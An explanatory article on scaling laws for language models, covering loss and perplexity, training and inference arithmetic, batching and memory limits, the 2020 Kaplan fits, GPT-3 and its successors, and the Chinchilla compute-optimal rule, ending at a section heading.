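# Scaling Laws for Language Model Size and the Trade-off Between Performance and Deployment Cost

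## Parameters, loss, and what it costs to run a model

A scaling law for language models is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error in predicting text falls as the model's size, the amount of training text, or the computation used in training increases. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted such formulas to models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They expected larger models to keep performing better, and AI developers have since cited such results as a reason to build bigger ones.

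Bigger models predict text better but cost more per use, and people disagree about which matters more in practice. Those who favor size argue that better prediction has brought better performance on the tasks people care about. Their critics reply that a developer trains a model once while its users run it billions of times, so customers who pay for each use will often choose a smaller model that does the job well enough. Developers can also improve a small model by training it on more text than the cheapest training recipe calls for (overtraining) or on a larger model's outputs (distillation).

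### Tokens and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example of a model that continues "So long and thanks for" with a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To write text, a program picks one token from such a list, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so each output token requires a separate run.

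The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, and the number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its list by several matrices, whose entries are the parameters. In the standard design, the number of parameters is roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the list's length, called the width. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left the table that turns tokens into numbers out of their count because the trend was cleaner without it.

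Pretraining adjusts the parameters, over a very large body of text, so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Pretraining loss measures how well this has worked on text that the developers held back. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Take the probability the model gave to each token that did come next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average. With invented probabilities, and one token per word, it goes like this:

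| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average, 3.07, is the loss. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 and the other probabilities stayed the same, the loss would fall to 2.61. A token that the model gave a very low probability adds a lot to the total, and a token that it gave a probability of 1 adds nothing.

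Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The two models above have perplexities of about 21.5 and 13.6. Sebastian Raschka gives some reference points. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of 1.39, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's case for a shared measure of progress, treats perplexity and loss as equivalent because each converts directly into the other. "Cross-entropy" and "log-perplexity" are other names for the loss.

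Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way. A low loss on news articles does not guarantee a low loss on program code. Loss also does not directly measure downstream performance, or how well a model does on tasks such as passing a test or fixing a bug. Raschka points out that a model can assign high probability to common patterns of text and still answer a question incorrectly, and that further training can make a model more useful in conversation without improving its perplexity on unrelated text. Still, he finds it fascinating how well loss correlates with how good models seem in real use.

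### Power laws

Most scaling laws for loss are power laws. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For model size the simplest form is

loss = (K / N)^a

where K is a constant and a, the exponent, sets how fast the loss falls. K depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. The exponent is what matters, and for language models it is small: Kaplan and colleagues put it at about 0.076 for model size, so that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95 and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Starting from an invented loss of 3.00 at 100 million parameters, the same exponent gives:

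| Parameters | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.00 | |
| 1 billion | 2.52 | 0.48 |
| 10 billion | 2.11 | 0.40 |
| 100 billion | 1.77 | 0.34 |
| 1 trillion | 1.49 | 0.28 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by 16%, so the absolute gain shrinks with each step. The number of parameters added grows tenfold each time, from 900 million in the first step to 900 billion in the last. Halving the loss takes about nine thousand times as many parameters, whereas it would take twice as many if the exponent were 1.

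Small differences in loss matter more than they seem to. A fall of 0.28 means that the model gives the right token about a third more probability, as a geometric average over every token of the text. A power law is also easy to extrapolate because it makes a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. A developer can fit the line to cheap small models and use it to predict the loss of an expensive large one before paying for it. The line cannot continue forever, because text is never wholly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero, though they saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

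### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. Two rules of thumb cover most of what follows:

producing one token ≈ 2N FLOP

training on D tokens ≈ 6ND FLOP

The 2 comes from matrix multiplication. For each token that passes through the model, the model multiplies each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations because the makers of GPUs, the chips that do most of this work, usually do so in their specifications.

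Training runs the same forward pass, then a backward pass, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers at Google DeepMind, derives how much computation the backward pass takes. For every matrix, the backward pass does two multiplications, each as large as the forward one. One gives the derivatives for the matrix's entries, which the training program uses to adjust them. The other gives the derivatives for the matrix's input, which the previous layer needs for its own calculation. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations per training token, and the two passes together take 6N. Epoch AI found that this two-to-one ratio of backward to forward computation doesn't hold everywhere. In the first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass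 derivatives to, the two passes take the same amount of computation, and with small training batches the ratio in the other layers can be three to one.

A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train and 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to process each token in a user's prompt or its own reply. After it has processed 3 trillion tokens for users, running it has taken more computation than training it. This threshold is three times the number of training tokens, whatever the model's size, and popular models pass it. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, wrote that the total cost of inference, or running a finished model, had reached and in some cases exceeded the cost of the initial training.

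Both rules leave out the arithmetic for attention, the operation in which each token in a transformer draws on every earlier token. This arithmetic grows, per token, with the length of the text. By the textbook's estimate, attention takes as much arithmetic in training as everything else combined once the number of tokens reaches eight times the model's width. For a width of about 8,000, that is about 64,000 tokens. Smaller models reach this point sooner. Google's Gemma 27B, with a width of 4,608, reaches it between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens.

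### Memory and batching

When a language model produces text, the processor often spends less time on arithmetic than on reading parameters from memory, because it must read all of them for each new token. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 1.48 billion parameters takes up 2.96 gigabytes. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) calculates that a consumer graphics card that reads 936 gigabytes a second needs at least 3.2 milliseconds for each pass through the model, which limits it to about 316 passes a second for a single user. On TPU v5e, a Google chip, the same model would need about 3.6 milliseconds to read its parameters and 0.015 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so the processor would be idle more than 99% of the time.

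Batching fixes much of this. The chip reads the parameters once and applies them to the next token of many users' texts in the same pass. Erdil puts the time for one pass, in the simplest case of one chip and short texts, as the larger of two quantities:

reading time = pN / B

arithmetic time = 2Nb / C

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, B the bytes the chip can read per second, C the FLOP it can do per second, and b the number of users in the batch. Reading and computing overlap, so only the longer of the two times counts. As long as reading takes longer, adding a user slows nobody down. The best batch size is pC / 2B, where the two times are equal. Beyond it, everyone waits longer and the chip time per token stops falling. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* puts this batch size at 240 for TPU v5e. A single user on that chip takes up 240 times as much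 chip time per token as each user in a full batch.

N appears in both formulas, so at any batch size a model with twice the parameters takes twice the chip time per token. The best batch size does not depend on N. A provider whose model attracts too few simultaneous requests to fill its batches pays more per token, and no choice of settings avoids the extra cost.

Batching has a limit of its own. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the system stores intermediate results for every earlier token in what engineers call the KV cache. The users share the parameters, but as imec's *What is your GPU* explains, each brings a separate cache, and the chip has to read all of them on every pass. How To Scale Your Model works through the case of LLaMA 2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on eight TPU v5e chips. The parameters take 26 gigabytes and the cache for a single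 text of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7. The theoretical ceilings, in tokens per second for all users together, are these:

| Users in the batch | With the original cache | With a cache one-fifth the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 240 |
| 8 | 659 | 1,429 |
| 16 | 788 | 2,212 |
| 64 | 923 | 3,757 |
| 240 | 964 | 4,529 |

With the original cache, the chips run out of memory at around 16 users, and each user gets about 49 tokens a second, compared with 201 for a single user. The smaller cache makes room for 64 users, and Meta adopted that kind of design in later Llama models. Reading a prompt is much easier for the hardware than writing a reply, because the whole prompt is available from the start and the chip can process hundreds of its tokens in one pass.

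Real systems fall short of these ceilings. *Inference Arithmetic*, an engineer's worked guide, cites benchmarks in which they reached 20 to 50% of the theoretical peak. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* measured a peak of 200 passes a second and found no improvement from batches larger than eight. The paper attributes this to the time spent reading parameters, but batching should spread that time across the batch, so the software overheads it also lists seem a better explanation.

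Large models need several chips, which must exchange partial results in every layer. Each exchange takes some minimum time however little data it carries. For this reason, according to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, the fastest speed at which a provider can serve a model is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. Erdil compared the theory with 2024 figures for two of Meta's models from one provider, Fireworks. Llama 3 8B ran at about 400 tokens a second and cost 20 cents per million tokens, while Llama 3 70B ran at about 150 tokens a second and cost 90 cents. The larger model has almost nine times the parameters. It was 2.7 times slower, close to the factor of 3 expected from the square root, and 4.5 times as expensive. Under the simple formula, it would have been nearly nine times as expensive. Differences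 in markup could account for most of that gap, since Erdil estimated the markup at less than a factor of two over the rent of the chips.

### Total and active parameters

All of this assumes that every token uses every parameter, which isn't true in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many alternative blocks, called experts, instead of one large block, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them, typically two. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters, but the number each token uses, called the active parameters, stays about the same.

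The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, so N in 2N and 6ND means the active count. Memory use depends on the total count, because the system has to store every expert. It also has to read nearly all of them for a large batch, because different users' tokens go to different experts. *Transformer Inference*, a set of notes on the textbook, calculates that if each token uses 2 experts out of 32, the provider needs batches 16 times larger to spread the time spent reading the parameters equally well.

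DeepSeek V3 has about 37 billion active parameters out of some 700 billion, according to *Batch Size Unlocks 1000x LLM Inference Efficiency*, a summary of a talk by the engineer Reiner Pope. It needs as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 37-billion-parameter model, but as much memory as a model 19 times larger. On chips with the proportions of TPU v5e, the best batch would grow from 240 users to about 4,500.

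## Loss as a power law and the case for larger models (2017–2021)

Before 2017, researchers expected more training data to improve a neural network but could not predict by how much. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness et al. (2017) at Baidu measured the effect for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They took subsets of each training set, each about twice the size of the last, searched for the best model at each size, and recorded its error on held-out data. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

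In all four areas, the error fell as a power law of the amount of data once the model had enough data to do better than guessing. Most of the measured exponents were between about 0.07 and 0.35, below the 0.5 or 1 that theory had suggested, and those for language were the smallest. For models that predict words, the exponent was 0.066, so halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text, compared with four times as much for an exponent of 0.5.

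Two very different network designs gave almost the same exponent. A better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, so developers could hope to compare designs on small datasets and then scale up the best one. The best model size also grew predictably with the amount of data, but more slowly, and doubling the parameters called for about 2.7 times as much text.

### The fits of 2020

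The Baidu study used types of models that transformers soon replaced. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, ran a similar study on transformers and varied model size, training text and computation separately. They built a dataset called WebText2 from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least three as a rough sign of quality. It held 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, of which they set aside 660 million to measure the loss. To see the effect of dataset size, they also trained on subsets as small as 22 million tokens. A standard run updated the parameters 250,000 times, using a batch of 524,288 tokens each time, and so went through the dataset almost six times.

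Among models with a similar number of parameters, shape had little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The group trained its models only on WebText2, but their loss on books, Wikipedia and a public archive of web pages fell with model size at nearly the same rate.

They fitted one power law to each of the three quantities. Each assumes that the other two are not holding the model back. C is the training computation in FLOP:

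| Quantity | Fitted loss | Effect of doubling it | Effect of a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | × 0.95 | × 0.84 | 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | × 0.94 | × 0.80 | 1,500 times |
| Computation | (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050 | × 0.97 | × 0.89 | 1 million times |

Computation has the smallest exponent because it has to pay for both a larger model and more text.

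A fourth formula covers the case in which size and text both limit the model:

loss = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

If a developer increases only model size or only training text, the term for the other stays the same and the gains shrink toward zero. With the 22 billion training tokens of WebText2, the formula predicts that the loss cannot fall below about 2.0, however large the model. A billion-parameter model trained on the same text already reaches about 2.4. The formula also implies that extra text helps a large model more than a small one. The best-known later formula, from 2022, dropped this interaction and added a term for size to a term for text. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) restored the interaction and cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

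### Splitting a training budget

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to divide it, since training takes about 6ND FLOP. Twice the parameters leaves half the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues worked out the best division from a formula for the loss partway through training:

loss = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of updates, counted as if the batch were very large. The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach if training went on forever, and the second is the part that more training would still remove. The second term falls quickly at first and then has little left to give. The first falls slowly but never runs out. Here is what the formula predicts for a billion-parameter model after 10,000 updates, and for three ways of spending ten times as much computation at the same batch size:

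| Use of the computation | Parameters | Updates | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 10,000 | 2.65 |
| Ten times as much, all on longer training | 1 billion | 100,000 | 2.40 |
| Ten times as much, all on size | 10 billion | 10,000 | 2.27 |
| Ten times as much, best division | 6 billion | 17,000 | 2.25 |

The best stopping point follows from the exponents. At a fixed compute budget, 1% more parameters lowers the first term, the loss the model would eventually reach, by about 0.076%. It also leaves 1% fewer updates, which raises the second term, the excess loss from stopping early, by 0.76%. The two effects cancel when the second term is a tenth of the first, so reaching a given loss takes the least compute if training stops while the model is still about 10% above its eventual loss. Researchers at the time usually trained to within about 2% of it, by the paper's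 estimate.

Kaplan and colleagues also read the best size directly off their training runs. Their standard batch was wastefully large for small models, so they first estimated how much computation each run would have needed with a better batch size. After this adjustment the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73, which leaves the number of tokens to grow as C^0.27. Ten times the computation should go into about five times the parameters and only twice the text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes the rule as two formulas, N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27, which give:

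| Training computation (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 8 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 2.8 |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 40 billion | 1.0 |
| 10²³ | 222 billion | 75 billion | 0.3 |

The largest runs in the study used about 10²¹ FLOP, so the last two rows are extrapolation.

Larger models also learned more from each token. The smallest models needed almost 100 times as many tokens as a very large one to reach the same loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) concluded that "big models may be more important than big data" and recommended more work on splitting one model across many chips. Favoring model size over data was the best guidance available for about two years, until *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion.

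### GPT-3

Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether a lower loss would improve results on useful tasks, and warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Four months later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), an OpenAI team that included several of the same researchers, tested both points in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models of the same design on 300 billion tokens each. The largest, GPT-3, had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all of its parameters for every token.

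They cited the scaling laws as their reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". Their 2.7-billion-parameter model took about as much computation as RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-parameter model from Facebook that had gone through far more text. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, likewise credit the rule with influencing the size of GPT-3 and of several models after it. The computation figures below come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022):

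| Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2,400 |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 860 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 390 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 230 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 110 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 45 |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 23 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 |

OpenAI did not follow the rule exactly. For GPT-3's training compute, the two formulas give about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, so GPT-3 was about a third of the recommended size and was trained on three times the recommended text.

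GPT-3's loss was close to the forecast. Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two orders of magnitude in computation and saw at most a slight departure from the power law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists their fit as 2.57 × C^−0.048, with C in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (one day of computation at 10¹⁵ operations a second). In the same units, the earlier fit is 2.66 × C^−0.050. At GPT-3's budget, the two fits give losses of 1.73 and 1.76. Some of this agreement is luck, because the two groups of models were trained on different mixtures of text, but the exponents can be compared fairly and are nearly the same.

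Brown and colleagues tested the models on tasks without further training. A few-shot prompt contains worked examples, usually 10 to 100, followed by a new case, while a zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no examples. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores rose steadily with model size, and few-shot scores rose faster than zero-shot scores.

Performance on some tasks improved smoothly. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose with every increase in model size and reached 71.2%, beating the best systems trained specifically for it. This fits the idea that larger models store more facts. On a set of analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, GPT-3 got 65.2% right, more than 10 points above the 13-billion-parameter model. The average applicant scored 57%.

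Accuracy on arithmetic rose suddenly with model size. The 13-billion-parameter model could add or subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time, and got every other kind of problem right less than 10% of the time. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. The group searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorization does not explain the result. It is harder to say how sudden the change was, because there was no model between these two sizes and an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

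Performance on a few tasks hardly improved with model size. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing gives 50%. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word. On ANLI, a set of deliberately hard questions about whether one sentence follows from another, every model smaller than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored at chance, and GPT-3 scored somewhat above it.

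Critics had pointed out that doubling model size had recently raised the best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by only 1.5 points. They concluded that ever larger hardware and datasets were "not the path forward". GPT-3 then scored 86.4%, against 68.0% for the previous record holder, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. But the 2.7-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 series also beat Turing-NLG. Much of the gain came from showing the model examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, which made clear that the answer had to be a single word. The format helped only the larger models in the series, raising GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowering the smallest model's by almost 20.

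Lower loss brought better results on most tasks, but the size of the gain varied widely, and the scaling laws could not predict it for any particular task. Brown and colleagues also thought that training on text prediction might have limits, since it weights every token equally. They acknowledged that models of GPT-3's size were "expensive and inconvenient" to run. They suggested distillation, reasoning that any one task needs only a few of a large model's skills, but nobody had yet tried it on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

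### The race to 530 billion parameters

Confidence in scaling grew in the year after GPT-3. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found that the same kind of law held for models of images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, quotes a participant who said the growth of abilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Several other participants expected the trend to continue well past GPT-3's size.

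Other developers built accordingly. Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had 178 billion parameters. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a joint project of Microsoft and NVIDIA, had 530 billion. The amount of text stayed roughly where OpenAI had left it:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
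| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 1.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

Google's LaMDA was an exception, with 137 billion parameters trained on 674 billion tokens. For comparison, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule of thumb from the 2022 revision as about 20 tokens per parameter.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, calculated that language models grew by five orders of magnitude between 2018 and 2022, after growing by seven between 1950 and 2018. They also found that since 2020 there had been many models below 20 billion parameters, many above 70 billion and few in between. They favored two explanations, though they were not highly confident in either. One was that researchers who wanted to beat GPT-3 mostly tried larger models. The other was that models above about 20 billion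 parameters need different methods of spreading the work over many chips, and developers who have adopted those methods get better value from a much larger model.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) compares models from tens of millions of parameters up to Gopher's 280 billion on 152 tasks. Size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognizing toxic language, and less with logic and mathematics.

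Megatron-Turing NLG allows a more direct comparison with GPT-3. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, ran it on several of the same benchmarks. These are the few-shot accuracies, in percent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| PiQA | Everyday physical tasks | 82.3 | 83.2 |
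| RACE-h | Reading, from English exams | 46.8 | 47.9 |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| HellaSwag | Likeliest next event | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| ANLI (round 2) | Whether one sentence follows from another | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on a passage | 77.5 | 84.8 |

The larger model scored higher on all seven tests, but on four of them the gap was about one point. It has three times the parameters, so it needs three times the arithmetic for each input or output token. Smith and colleagues credit the gain to their careful selection of training text as well as to size. The choice of prompt could matter far more than either. On RACE-h, Gopher scored 71.6% with a different prompt format, nearly 24 points above a model almost twice its size.

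Training the 530-billion-parameter model took more than 10 terabytes of memory, or 20 bytes per parameter, because the program had to store running averages and high-precision copies as well as the parameters themselves. Smith and colleagues spread each copy of the model over 280 GPUs, and each GPU performed 113 to 126 trillion operations a second, against a theoretical maximum of 312 trillion. The finished model takes about 1.06 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so anyone running it needs at least 14 of these 80-gigabyte GPUs to hold the parameters.

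### The limits that Kaplan and colleagues saw

The 2020 paper was more cautious than the developers who later raced to build larger models. Its discussion section notes that power laws bring diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.050, each 10% cut in loss takes about eight times as much computation.

The group also found that their scaling laws must eventually contradict each other. Their rule increases the amount of training text only as C^0.27, so the law for text lets the loss fall no faster than about C^−0.03. The law for computation predicts a faster fall, C^−0.050, and so eventually a lower loss than the available text allows. They estimated that this would happen at about 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens, a loss of 1.7 and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, each uncertain by about a factor of ten either way. They expected the laws to fail at or before that point, and conjectured that a transformer might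 by then have learned everything that can reliably be learned from text.

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues described the point at which they expected their predictions to break down as "many orders of magnitude away in both compute and model size". Within two years, Megatron-Turing NLG had reached that amount of computation, taking 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule. For that much computation, Kaplan's rule would still have called for a model twice as large, with about a trillion parameters.

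In follow-up work on images, video and mathematics, Henighan and colleagues added a constant to the power law to estimate the part of the loss that no model can remove.

Nobody could explain the exponents, either. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust the laws. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offered the first theory that predicts the exponent for the amount of training text in modern language models. The theory uses two measurable properties of the text, which are how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context grows. Its predictions matched models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained on two small datasets.

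The allocation rule recommends runs that stop early, but the group said they had not tried higher learning rates (larger steps at each update) for such runs, and this turned out to matter. Porian and colleagues later reproduced the rule and traced its error to training settings that suited small models poorly and to computation that the original count had left out.

### The cost of running the larger model

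This recipe minimizes the computation needed for training, and figures in the paper's Appendix B.3 can be used to work out its effect on deployment cost. The appendix compares two models that reach the same loss. One follows the usual practice and trains to within 2% of the loss it would eventually reach, while the other follows the efficient recipe and stops at 10%. To make up for stopping early, the second model has to be larger by a factor of (1.10 / 1.02)^(1/0.076), or about 2.7. It needs 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less total training computation.

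Suppose the smaller model has N parameters and D training tokens. It takes 6ND FLOP to train, so the larger model saves 0.65 × 6ND, or 3.9ND. But every token that the larger model processes for a user costs 2 × 2.7N instead of 2N, an extra 3.4N. The saving is gone after 3.9ND / 3.4N tokens, which is about 1.15D. In other words, once the larger model has produced about 1.15 times as many tokens as the smaller one was trained on, it has become the more expensive of the two. For a smaller model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, the totals for training and use together are these:

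| Tokens processed for users | Smaller model, 10 billion parameters | Larger model, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| 1.15 trillion | 8.3 × 10²² | 8.3 × 10²² |
| 3 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| 10 trillion | 2.6 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10²³ |

As use increases, the ratio approaches 2.7. The two models have the same loss, so the larger one costs more without performing better on this measure.

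The figure of 1.15 is only illustrative, because researchers later revised the fits behind it. It also counts arithmetic rather than money. A FLOP used to serve users can cost more than one used in training, because chips lose time reading parameters from memory. That would make the break-even point come earlier.

Kaplan and colleagues did mention, in one sentence of Appendix B.4, that a smaller model is useful when the cost of inference matters. The appendix shows that a model can be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size with only about 20% more training computation. By the same arithmetic as before, a model at 0.6 times the best size needs about twice the training text. Each token it processes takes 40% less arithmetic, so it makes up for the extra training computation after processing 1.5 times as many tokens as the best-sized model had in training. The paper doesn't develop the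 idea further, and researchers worked it out in full only in 2023 and 2024.

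## Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text (2022)

In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which gave a different answer to how a training budget should be divided between parameters and text. It concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, so a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its training text. By this rule, the largest models of the time had far too many parameters for the text they had seen. To test the rule, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher but more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests and needed about a quarter of the arithmetic per token to run.

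### Three estimates of the best size

The team trained over 400 models with roughly 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given amount of training compute.

The training-curve method used the loss recorded throughout each run. The team trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. For each of 1,500 amounts of computation, they found the run with the lowest loss at that point and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had seen. They then fitted power laws to these sizes and token counts.

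For the equal-computation method, the team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving each one just enough text to use up the budget. Loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because the smallest models had too few parameters to do well and the largest had too little text. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and fitted a power law to the nine lowest points.

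For the formula method, they fitted a single equation to the final losses of all these runs:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of text. The second term is the loss due to having too few parameters, and the third is the loss due to having too little training text. In theory, α is 0.5 for simple two-layer networks, and β is at most 0.5. The fitted values were α = 0.34, β = 0.28, E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

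Here is how the best size and the best amount of text grow with computation under each method, and how much text each method calls for at two sizes:

| Method | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as | Tokens for 67 billion parameters | Tokens for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 1.5 trillion | 21 trillion |
| Equal computation | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 1.7 trillion | 27 trillion |
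| Formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 4.1 trillion | 94 trillion |

With an exponent of 0.50, a model trained with ten times the computation should have 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the text. Under Kaplan's rule, it would have had about five times the parameters and twice the text. The three methods agree that parameters and text should grow roughly equally, but they disagree on the amount of text. At a trillion parameters, the formula gives about four times as much text as the other two methods. The team attributed the gap to a slight curve in the data at large scale, but the main cause was a fitting error identified in 2024.

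### The best split of a fixed budget

The formula makes it possible to derive the best split directly. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a budget of C leaves D = C / 6N tokens for a model with N parameters. Putting that into the formula gives the loss as a function of size alone:

loss = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and raises the third. Making the model 1% larger cuts the size term by about α percent of itself, and the loss of 1% of the text raises the text term by about β percent of itself. At the best size the two changes cancel:

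αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND gives:

N = G × (C / 6)^(β / (α + β))

D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(α / (α + β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget. In the published fit, α is larger than β, so the best number of tokens per parameter rises slowly as the budget grows.

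Developers have mostly used a simpler rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which fits the equal-growth case. Then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and the best size is the square root of C / 120. Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing by 120 gives 4.8 × 10²¹, whose square root is about 69 billion parameters, and 20 times that is about 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

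By the same reasoning, a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) needs about 4 trillion training tokens, but OpenAI used only 300 billion. A trillion-parameter model is the best choice only with about 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, some 200 times what Gopher used.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

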